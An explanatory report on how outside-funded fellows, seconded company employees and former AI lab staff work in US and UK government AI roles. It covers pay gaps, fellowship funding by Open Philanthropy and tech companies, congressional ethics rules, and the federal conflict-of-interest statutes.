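# Industry-funded fellows and AI lab staff in government AI roles

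## Who pays for outside AI experts in government

Outside AI experts in government either work in a legislature, agency or public institute while another organisation pays them, or come from an AI company and may go back to one. One may draft hearing questions for a US senator on a stipend from a foundation. Another may leave a research job at a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) to test those models for the British government. Governments bring in these experts because they employ few of their own. The experts have outside ties, such as a salary from another organisation or shares in a company whose products the government may restrict.

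A philanthropy may pay a fellow, a company may keep paying its engineer during a stint in government, and a ministry may hire a former lab researcher outright. These arrangements have little in common except that the expert comes from outside government, though public debate tends to lump these people together.

### Why governments run short

Congress used to have its own office of technical experts, which it created because it was uneasy about relying on outsiders. In 1963, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees took expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. In 1972 Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the likely effects of new technologies. Over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background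 papers and other studies.

In 1995, during a drive to shrink government, Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Critics had called its reports slow, costly and sometimes biased, but mainly argued that it duplicated work other bodies could do. Congress never repealed the statute, so the office still exists in law. It was not expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* puts it at $22 million a year and around 200 staff when it closed. The nearest replacement is a science and technology team that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, set up in 2019. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that the team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the publication that the team was "better than nothing"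 but not an equivalent substitute.

House committees also lost staff in 1995. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 1,947 committee staff in 1994 and 1,258 in 1995. He worked from telephone directories, and some of the fall may be relabelling, since the number of people listed under House officers and officials rose by 297 that year. Even if all 297 came from committees, nearly 400 committee posts disappeared. The numbers never recovered, and Petersen's 2023 count of 1,170 is 40 percent below 1994. First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* reports that the House leadership of 1995 also cut staff at the audit agency and the Congressional Research Service by more than a fifth.

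According to First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, House office budgets have stayed flat since 2023, staffing began to fall again in 2025, and offices have turned to interns and other temporary staff in place of permanent juniors. Co-Equal, a nonprofit that works on congressional capacity, notes that as of 2019 most policy staff on Capitol Hill had only one or two years of experience. An office short of money and experienced staff finds it easy to accept a technically trained fellow who costs it nothing.

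Federal agencies' shortage of technologists is partly self-inflicted. The Trump administration pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government posts in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Most of them were presumably not AI specialists, but that is far more than the government has recently recruited. LawAI's *US Tech Force* counts around 250 hires in the previous administration's year-long AI talent drive.

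The main US body for testing advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million and the cost of everything the administration has asked of it at up to $84 million. At IFP's assumed all-in cost of roughly $350,000 per technical employee, CAISI's entire budget would cover about 43 such people and leave nothing for computing power or outside contracts. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is much larger, with approximately 200 staff, including policy and operations as well as research, according to its 2026 advertisement for a director.

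### The pay gap

Ordinary federal salaries in Washington stop at $197,200 in 2026, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* offers $320,000 to $850,000, or 1.6 to 4.3 times the federal ceiling. The job is to study the dangers of advanced models, which is close to what a government testing body does.

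Stock awards widen the pay gap between AI labs and government. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). A few very large grants can raise an average, so the typical employee probably received less. Still, the average is more than seven times the top ordinary federal salary, and it excludes cash pay.

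Some governments make exceptions to their pay rules. According to IFP, NIST has special authorities to pay senior researchers above the ceiling. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's August 2026 advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000, outside the usual civil service framework for digital jobs. Nearly half of the pay in the top band is a "technical allowance" added to base pay. AISI was also granted exceptions from normal recruitment rules because it needed skills that it could not find elsewhere in government, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

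Pay probably explains most of the government's reliance on outside experts when those experts could otherwise be training frontier models. It explains much less in Congress, which often needs people who can tell a good technical claim from a bad one. Kosar argues in the Transformer article that Congress could hire such people itself but has chosen not to. He regards privately funded fellowships as broadly good, but also as a symptom of that choice. Founders Pledge argues in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that government cannot fix the problem alone because its hiring is slow and its pay is low, and notes that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go to work there. Founders Pledge was recommending a fellowship programme to donors when it made this argument, but the pay figures support at least the point about low pay.

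### Five routes in

An **outside-paid fellow** works for a fixed term in a government office, called the host office, with funding from an outside organisation. The Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress place fellows in Congress this way.

An **IPA assignment**, named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a state or local government or a qualifying nonprofit for up to two years, with a possible two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. An AI company cannot lend an engineer this way, because the regulation in the eCFR, the online federal rulebook, requires an organisation outside the listed categories to prove that it is a nonprofit and that a principal function is to offer advice, research or similar services to governments or universities. The nonprofit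 does not have to name its donors in the paperwork.

A **company employee on leave** takes a government job and a government salary but never resigns from the company. The US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme, is the main current example. This route is unusual because of restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of company shares that the employee receives only when a vesting date or condition is met. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) describes the expected case, in which an employee is on unpaid leave and their RSUs keep vesting each quarter, provided only that they remain employed at the company.

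A **secondee** works in government on loan from another employer, remains its employee, and is expected to return to it. British departments use secondments from industry, and AISI mentions them in its advertisement as an alternative to direct employment.

A **lab recruit** has left an AI company and works for the government, on the government's payroll.

| Route | Who pays now? | Who can end the posting? | What does the person still own? | Where next? |
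|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-paid fellow | A foundation, nonprofit or company, usually through a fellowship programme | The programme or the host office | Any investments they brought with them | A government job, a think tank or an AI company |
| IPA assignment | The home employer, the agency or both | Either organisation, at any time | The home job and its benefits, plus any investments | Back to the home employer |
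| Company employee on leave | The agency pays the salary; company shares go on vesting | The agency; the company controls the leave | The company job, vested shares and unvested RSUs | The same company, or another that works with the programme |
| Secondee | The home employer, the host office or both, as they agree | Either side, under the secondment agreement | The home job and usually any shares | Back to the home employer |
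| Lab recruit | The government | The government, as employer | Vested shares, unless sold; unvested RSUs usually lapse | Another public post, a research group or a lab |

The table gives typical cases, and individual contracts vary. It shows most clearly how much each kind of expert could lose by quarrelling with the old employer. An IPA assignment must end at once if the person loses the home job. An employee on leave who resigns from the company would ordinarily forfeit anything that has not yet vested. Lab recruits have already left and taken that loss, so they can publish a damning evaluation of the old lab and keep the same salary, although any shares they still hold may fall in value.

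### Conflicts of interest and the tools against them

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could bias official work, or could reasonably appear to. Suppose an engineer with shares in a frontier lab joins a government institute that tests AI models. If she is asked to judge whether that lab's new model is safe to release, she has an *actual* conflict, because her answer may affect the value of her shares. If she works on data-centre security this year but will move to the model-testing team in the spring, she has a *potential* conflict. If she has sold all her shares and doesn't want a job at the lab, but is asked to assess a model that her former team there built, she has a *perceived* conflict. She may be impartial, but an outsider would still have reason to question it.

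*Recusal* means standing aside from a decision in which one has an interest, as when the engineer hands her old lab's model to a colleague. It is the basic rule for US federal employees. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars them from taking part in matters in which they have a financial interest, and OPM's guidance includes the interests of close family and of an organisation with which the employee is connected. But if the institute hired the engineer for her knowledge of that lab, recusal keeps her off the work where she would be most useful.

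*Divestment* means selling or giving up the holding that creates the conflict. If the engineer sells her shares before her first day, she still has her friendships at the lab and any hope of going back.

A *firewall* is a set of rules and access controls that keeps a person away from certain decisions or information, or keeps information from reaching their funder or employer. The institute might block the engineer's account from opening any file on her old lab. It might also forbid her to tell the lab what testers found in a rival's model. Recusing her from her old lab's cases would not stop her from sharing those findings.

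### Three different worries

People who object to these arrangements have at least three distinct things in mind, and a safeguard against one may do little about another.

One worry is that the person will serve a company's commercial interest. It is strongest for an employee on leave and a company secondee, because both still belong to a business that government decisions can help or harm. It applies to a lab recruit for as long as they hold shares. It is weaker for a fellow whose programme takes company money, because the fellow does not share in the company's profits. For an IPA assignee from a university, it arises only from private investments or outside work.

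A separate concern is that a funder will advance its policy views through the people it pays, even if nobody gains financially. A foundation that wants stricter or looser AI rules can pay for fellows who already agree with it and never issue an instruction. This concern applies mainly to outside-paid fellows and to IPA assignees from nonprofits with a policy agenda. It is also the hardest to address by law, because a statute about financial interests has little bearing on a funder with no financial interest in the outcome. A lab recruit on a government salary has no funder in this sense, but may well bring opinions from their old workplace.

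Officials may also favour a former or future employer, even if they own no shares in it. They may go easy on old colleagues, or on a company that might later offer them a job. Every route carries this risk to some degree. For secondees, IPA assignees and employees on leave, the future employer is already known. The Tech Force advertises the prospect of a company job. Fortune (2026) reports that members can apply for full-time jobs at partner companies after two years, and that the companies have promised to consider them. OPM lists "helping create paths" into the private sector among the partners' contributions. Fellows and lab recruits may not know who their next employer will be, but the pay gap gives them a continuing reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

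## Fellows in Congress paid by foundations and AI companies

A nonprofit raises money to fund a congressional fellowship, and the fellow needs another job when it ends a year or two later. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that places specialists in AI and biotechnology, runs one of the main programmes. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reprints Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, sets out the steps.

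Candidates answer written questions, interview, give references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon makes most of its offers by the end of November. From January to March, the new fellows train part-time and online, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet people who work in the field. In April and May they look for a host office. Fellows decide which offices to approach, Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, and the offices decide whom to take. Fellows usually start in the summer. Horizon pays them a salary of $130,000, or at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 in place of benefits. The host office's staff direct their work. After twelve months, fellows may get a second term.

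A funder has the most power before a programme begins, when the funder can decide that a fellowship on AI should exist and that the fellows should arrive in time for a particular bill. The funder could then ask for a say in the selection criteria, propose speakers for the training, or encourage the programme to favour certain offices when it makes introductions. Horizon does help match fellows with offices, and its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) lists "helping identify good matches" among the duties. Once a fellow is at work, a funder could call them directly. When the fellowship ends, the funder could pay for another term, offer the fellow a job, or fund a think tank that offers one.

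An office can turn down any candidate, but it may have few to choose from. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) counts 36 congressional fellows from her programme for about 90 openings. Fellows therefore have much of the say over where they work, often with the programme's advice.

### Horizon and Open Philanthropy

Horizon's first large grant came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has long worried that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and it is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers will do the most good. Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy set aside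 nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows.

Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young led the AI work of the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. By the autumn of 2023 each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Horizon had also placed fellows with the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. Another Horizon fellow, in the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had recently proposed that companies should need a government licence to work on advanced AI, an idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt. Blumenthal's office would not tell Politico whether the fellow was helping with the proposal.

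Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which a licensing law would probably cover. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

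Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain, and he accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description doesn't match how Blumenthal's fellow was funded, since Horizon was paying the fellow with a foundation's grant. The fellow's link to OpenAI was a past job, and it would have been just as strong if the Senate had paid the salary.

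Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied any financial motive. He said that the OpenAI grant bought no shares and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz had one, but he promised to put any return into his philanthropy. If he keeps that promise, a rise in Anthropic's value will not make him richer, but it will give his foundation more to spend on AI policy.

It is also unclear whether licensing would have helped the companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that it would entrench the few firms able to cope with it. Levine replied that the rules would fall only on firms building the most powerful systems, which would give smaller rivals an advantage. Both could be right, since a licence would cost the leading firms money now but might keep out challengers later. Altman wanted licensing, while Jack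 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". It is therefore unclear which position a funder who wanted to enrich both companies would have asked its fellows to take.

The charge that Open Philanthropy was buying attention for its own concerns is harder to dismiss. Raji feared that talk of existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, answered that the programme pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and does not direct fellows to particular offices. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it welcomed ideological diversity and that candidates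 need not hold any particular worldview. Horizon's web page on the fellowship no longer carried that language when Politico checked.

Even without screening, applicants select themselves. An effective altruism opportunities board lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the same heading, "Global catastrophic risks", and people who look for jobs there are more likely than the average engineer to share Open Philanthropy's worries. Horizon also recruits through ordinary university careers offices, as the Binghamton page shows. Finding out how far the funder's circle has shaped the cohort would require a survey of the fellows' opinions.

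Two years later, conservative critics made a similar criticism over a different policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connected Horizon to export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support because China could use the chips for military AI. In a profile of one fellow, who worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Horizon credited her with "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks hosted another fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

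The timing is weak evidence, because national security hawks had their own reasons to want export controls. Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct all of the work. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

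The export-control story is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 complaint that Horizon was working for the AI industry's benefit. The GAIN AI Act would limit which customers a chipmaker such as Nvidia could serve first, and Altman had argued that American firms were not short of high-end chips. If a fellow did shape the bill, it suited the policy views of Horizon's early backers better than the interests of the companies.

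David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about secrecy. He told Politico that funding fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through an apparently independent foundation. Levine stressed that the two organisations were separate. He said Horizon's founders had begun as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but even then the foundation took no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when Politico asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on fellows since the first grant. Skaggs had the stronger argument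 in calling for full disclosure.

### AI companies and the AAAS cohort

AI companies helped fund a second group of fellows, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) sent to the Senate in 2023. AAAS is a science nonprofit that has placed fellows in Congress and federal agencies for about 50 years. The federal government, science foundations and nonprofits provide most of the money for its main programme.

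Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, had the idea for an AI group. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that he was still advising Microsoft's chief executive and was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he told the head of AAAS, Sudip Parikh, that Congress was about to legislate on AI and that, after the upcoming class of fellows, the next would not start until September 2024. Parikh agreed to add specialists at once. Mundie wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia all gave money. AAAS put the five companies' share of the funding at roughly 35 percent. Google and OpenAI had never given to AAAS before.

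AAAS called the group its "rapid response cohort". Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had spent almost two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, interviewed on August 15, received an offer on August 18 and flew to Washington on August 30. The six fellows went to work for Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly and for the Senate Banking Committee. Heinrich and Rounds already had Horizon fellows. According to Wagstaff, two of the six had worked for large technology companies, one at Google and the other at both Microsoft and Meta.

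Mundie told Bordelon that the fellowship was entirely his own initiative and that good policy requires talking to people who build the technology. Julia MacKenzie, the AAAS official in charge of programmes, said that none of the companies could influence who became a fellow or which office took them. Stretton objected that most people would be concerned if large banks funded staff on the Banking Committee.

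The host offices argued instead that senators make their own decisions. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, then chair of the Banking Committee, said Brown would always stand up to industry. Heinrich's office had told Politico in October that its Horizon fellow always worked under senior staff. These assurances are probably sincere, but they don't answer the worry, because staff decide which options a senator sees. An aide to Wyden was franker and told Bordelon that offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed". The aide said Wyden would like enough money for permanent experts, which would reduce the need for fellowships.

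Wagstaff's year with Kelly is an example of what such a fellow does. She analysed AI bills, met companies and federal agencies to hear what they wanted, and trained the office's staff to use AI. She also listed ideas for legislation, which Kelly ranked. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which Kelly and Rounds introduced in July 2024. It would have the Commerce Department run a public campaign to teach people what AI can and cannot do. An AI company could easily accept that bill, since it places no requirements on developers. But Wagstaff had a good independent reason for it, because lawyers, among others, were relying on court cases that chatbots had invented, to the detriment of their clients. Nothing in her account suggests that a funder influenced the bill, though a sceptic couldn't tell from the bill alone whether one had.

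### Why it isn't enough to keep funders out of selection

AAAS, Open Philanthropy and all five technology companies except Microsoft stress that funders do not choose the fellows. If that is true, it rules out the crudest abuse, in which a company picks a loyal employee and has a nonprofit pay the salary, but several other kinds of abuse remain possible.

Mundie did not need to choose the fellows, because he had already proposed the fellowship's subject, its timing and the kind of office it would serve, and the companies knew all three when they gave money. A company that thinks Congress will write friendlier laws with engineers on staff can leave the choice of engineers to AAAS. AAAS also knows that the companies can decline to pay for another year. Fellows may know who is paying, and they know which companies offer the highest salaries in their field.

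Barring funders from the selection process also doesn't stop other people in industry from helping to choose who advises senators on AI. AAAS was still sending AI fellows to Congress in 2025, when it chose six from more than 230 candidates. In a university profile of one of the six, Wood (2025) writes that the fellow's interviewers included corporate chief technology officers. He doesn't name their companies, which may not have given AAAS any money.

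A promise about selection also doesn't cover what happens during the placement. POGO, which places congressional fellows itself, limits its conversations with them to pay, personnel matters and administration. Its fellows also agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. Rules like these address the conflict itself, which is that someone with an interest in a decision is paying a person who works on it. Letting a nonprofit choose the fellow makes that conflict less dangerous but doesn't remove it.

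TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed technologists in Congress since 2016, gave up corporate money. Its founder, Travis Moore, was Representative Henry Waxman's legislative director when he had to work out a position on a complicated cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a big technology company, and doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable". TechCongress began with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. By late 2023, Moore told Bordelon, it had gone two years without corporate funding and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. It also looks for people with a general interest in technology policy and treats an applicant who wants to work only on AI as a red flag, which makes it hard for a funder to buy attention for one subject.

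Moore claims that fellows with technical knowledge are "firmer checks on special interests". His own story is good evidence that such fellows are needed, because one in Congress would have spared him the trip to the company. His claim is much stronger for TechCongress than for AAAS's 2023 cohort. Any competent fellow can tell a senator when a lobbyist is bluffing, but if the lobbyist comes from Microsoft and Microsoft helps to pay the fellow, the senator also has to trust that the money didn't influence the advice.

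Programmes that refuse company money can still take money from foundations, some of which have views on AI. Impala, a database of nonprofits and their grants, lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to AAAS. Zwetsloot described the AAAS grant as leftover general funds that would help AAAS launch its AI programme. The sums are modest, but they connect the three programmes financially, despite their separate names.

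Unlike TechCongress, the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation put the companies' names on its fellowships. In 2023 it had a technology fellow "presented by" Google in the office of Representative Barbara Lee and another "presented by" Facebook in the office of Representative Bennie Thompson. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, who generally supports technology fellowships, compared the branding to the logos on racing cars. He thought it was probably legal and almost certainly unethical. Google and Meta said they had no influence over the choice of fellows or offices. The branding did make the source of the money clear to Lee's office, which is an advantage over the AAAS arrangement.

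### What the House and Senate allow

The House bans private funding of its official business. In 1977 a House commission concluded that there should be a "wall" between official and private money, and the House soon extended the ban to donated labour. It made an exception for internships and fellowships that mainly educate the participant and give no undue advantage to special interests. The House Ethics Committee explained these rules in a 1990 letter to members, which is still in its manual. The Senate has a similar ban and exception.

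Politico's October article attributed Horizon's right to pay fellows on Capitol Hill to a different legal basis, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets federal agencies borrow staff. The Examiner later repeated the claim, but it is probably wrong for members' offices. Neither ethics committee relies on the IPA in its guidance on fellows, and both accept fellows who stay on a company's payroll. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) includes private-sector employees in its definition of a fellow, and the House committee gives the example of a scientist whose pharmaceutical company keeps paying her. Companies cannot lend staff under the IPA, so Congress must be relying on something else, and the educational exception fits. The IPA may well cover Horizon's placements in federal agencies.

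A House office may choose its fellows but may not raise money for a programme that supplies them. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) warns offices against giving a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, or anyone else affiliated with the fellow, apart from adding to the fellow's own knowledge. Read literally, that would keep a fellow with Google's name on the fellowship away from most technology policy. But the manual's own example is less strict, allowing a pharmaceutical scientist to work for the House Science Committee if she avoids legislation that will "directly benefit" her company. The manual also leaves unclear whether the sponsor is the nonprofit that runs a programme or the company that pays for it.

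The Senate's wording is more specific but inconsistent. The main text of the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars a fellow from working on issues related to a funder's interests if the money comes "primarily" from a single company, individual or industry. The five technology companies' 35 percent share did not make them AAAS's primary funders, so this text would let the AAAS fellows work on AI. An answer to a common question further down the same page has no such threshold and bars fellows from issues related to the interests of any outside entity that funds the programme. Under that version, Microsoft's contribution alone might have kept all six fellows away from the AI bills they were sent to work on.

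Moskovitz and Tuna paid for Horizon's first cohort through Open Philanthropy and might count as a single source. The rule is harder to apply to Horizon because the Senate Ethics Committee doesn't define "interest". If the word covers a funder's views on policy, a foundation with views on AI policy could not be the main funder of a fellow who works on AI. If it covers only money, the rule doesn't address the most serious complaint against Horizon. Senate fellows must also avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest involving their sponsor, but the committee advises on individual cases according to their facts.

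Under the educational exception, the supervising senator must decide that a fellowship exists mainly to teach the fellow, not to get the office's ordinary work done. But Open Philanthropy advertised that its fellows would be "drafting legislation", and senators' aides openly say they take fellows because they are short of staff. A strict reading of the exception would end many placements, including some that nobody objects to.

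Enforcement depends mostly on the host office. The House committee says its rules technically cannot be enforced against people who are not House employees, so it recommends that offices get fellows to agree to behave well. The Senate requires full-time fellows who stay more than 90 days to agree to follow its code of conduct. It also requires supervisors to file forms reporting who pays these fellows, but POGO found many of the forms missing or incomplete.

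POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* reports that the American Nuclear Society paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 while he worked for the Senate energy committee in 2016. Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked him by name for his work on a large energy bill that the society had endorsed and that would probably have benefited its members. POGO concluded that this appeared to break Senate rules. The society said that it kept its fellows at arm's length and obeyed all ethics laws. POGO could connect Reinke to the bill because Murkowski had thanked him publicly, but offices don't usually reveal which bills a fellow works on, so it's unclear how common such cases are.

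### The programmes in 2026

Horizon has kept growing despite the criticism. By January 2026, according to one of its job advertisements, it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training 35 more, its largest group so far. These totals include fellows at think tanks and federal agencies, so the number in Congress is much smaller. In the advertisement, Horizon named a shortage of staff as the main obstacle to further growth, which suggests that funding is not an obstacle.

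Horizon now has more listed donors, but the public can learn less about them. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropies, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Examiner. In 2024 its biggest listed funders were National Philanthropic Trust, with $7.5 million, and Vanguard Charitable, with $3.4 million, according to Grantable, a database of grants from tax filings. Both manage donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose owners recommend where the money goes. The filings name the account's manager but not its owner. Horizon told the Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, but outsiders can't check that from these records or tell how much of the 2024 money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

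TechCongress placed 15 fellows in 2026. Its *Where They're Serving* mentions AI in the descriptions of nine of them, who are spread across both parties and cover AI regulation, data centres, the future of work and national security. One works for Rounds, whose office had a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow in 2023. Rounds has been one of the leading senators on AI for at least three years, and outsiders have paid for some of his office's expertise in at least two of those years.

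Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute complained in 2023 that fellows typically leave Congress within a year or two, taking their knowledge with them. The figures partly support him. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* reports that 35 of the program's 130 fellows, or 27 percent, had become full-time congressional staff by December 2025. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third did, which he blamed on tight budgets. Horizon claims that over 90 percent of its alumni have taken full-time jobs in policy or government, but it counts a far wider range of jobs than TechCongress does, so the two rates can't be compared. AAAS's AI fellows include academics who plan to return to their universities. Wagstaff is back at Oregon State University, and the fellow in Wood's profile planned to return to her engineering department in Texas.

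Neither chamber seems to have opened a formal inquiry into these programmes or written a rule for AI fellows since the Politico articles. When an office hires its fellow, the outside salary ends, and so does the existing ban on working on the funder's issues. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow, and the energy committee hired Reinke. Such hires give Congress the permanent experts Kosar wants it to have, after the funder has paid for their training and their introduction to the office.

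## Outside staff in US federal agencies

Section 209 of the federal criminal code bans outside pay for government work in the executive branch, independent agencies and the District of Columbia. It does not cover Congress, so a foundation may pay a Senate fellow's salary but may be committing a crime if it pays an official in a federal agency. Outside experts in an agency must also comply with Section 208, the basic recusal rule, which bars them from taking part in matters that affect their own finances.

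### The two statutes

Section 209 bars federal officials from receiving a salary, or a supplement to one, from anyone other than the US government as compensation for their government work. The payer also breaks the law, and both risk a fine or prison. The Justice Department traces the ban to the principle that no official should "serve two masters".

Most disputes are about the words "as compensation for". An official who rents out a house has outside income, but the tenant isn't paying for government work. The Justice Department looks for an "intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government job.

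The statute also has exceptions, listed in OpenJurist's *18 U.S.C. § 209*. State and local governments may contribute to a federal official's pay. Officials can stay in a former employer's pension or stock bonus plan. Unpaid government workers and "special government employees", who serve no more than 130 days a year, can keep a company salary. In the 1980s, companies in an Executive Exchange Program nominated employees to work in government for a year and kept paying them, while the government paid them nothing.

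Section 208 bars an official from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that will affect the official's own finances. According to a government summary, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, the interests that count as the official's own include those of a spouse, a minor child, an employer, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job. An engineer on leave from an AI company must therefore treat the company's financial interests as her own, even if she owns no shares in it.

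A "particular matter" can be a contract, a grant or an investigation. It can also be a policy that focuses on a small, identifiable group, such as the developers of the most advanced AI models, rather than on the whole economy. The matter must also have a close causal link to the financial interest, so a remote chance that a decision will eventually help a company isn't enough.

Section 209 applies whatever the payer's motive, so it can also apply to a foundation that wants only to spread its views. Section 208 covers only financial interests, and it doesn't cover those of donors to the official's employer, which matters a great deal for IPA assignments.

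### IPA assignments and Schmidt's money

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets a university or qualifying nonprofit keep paying someone it lends to a federal agency. Without the Act, a nonprofit that did this would seriously risk breaking section 209. The regulation requires the person to have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days in a career position, presumably to stop organisations from hiring people just to place them in government. OPM, the federal personnel office, tells agencies to write an agreement for each assignment that covers its goals, the benefits to each side, pay, supervision and the conflict-of-interest laws.

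Assignees must obey section 208 no matter who pays their salary. A separate exemption lets academics on leave from a university work on general policies that affect it, as long as those policies don't single it out. A Stanford computer scientist could help write rules for AI research grants to all universities, but couldn't help decide whether a particular grant goes to Stanford or Berkeley. The exemption doesn't cover people on leave from a think tank or a company.

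The best-known dispute over outside money in an agency concerns Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, including AI. Schmidt had founded Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation set up as a limited liability company. A letter from Senator Charles Grassley (2023) cites a Politico report that this legal status kept it from funding IPA posts directly. But it could give money to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit that ran a fellowship programme called the Day One Project.

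In August 2021, the deputy chief of staff for workforce at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wrote in an email that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden who would join OSTP as a Day One fellow. After six weeks, he became OSTP's acting chief of staff and the fellowship ended. In January, OSTP (2022) announced his permanent appointment to the post.

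Politico broke the story that March, and Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt's charity paid salaries of 2 Biden science advisors* (2022) summarises its findings. Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid two of the office's staff, and more than a dozen officials there had some association with Schmidt. He had stakes in Abacus.AI, an AI start-up, and Sandbox AQ, which works on AI and quantum technology. He also sat on the board of Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military.

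The strongest objections came from the office's own legal team. Rachel Wallace, then general counsel, and her colleagues repeatedly warned in emails about possible conflicts of interest involving Schmidt. Wallace told Politico that they had noticed "a large number of staff" with financial ties to Schmidt Futures and worried about the influence it could have through them. Officials under Eric Lander, the office's director until early 2022, also tried to get Schmidt's foundation to pay for more staff, according to *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office* in Becker's Hospital Review.

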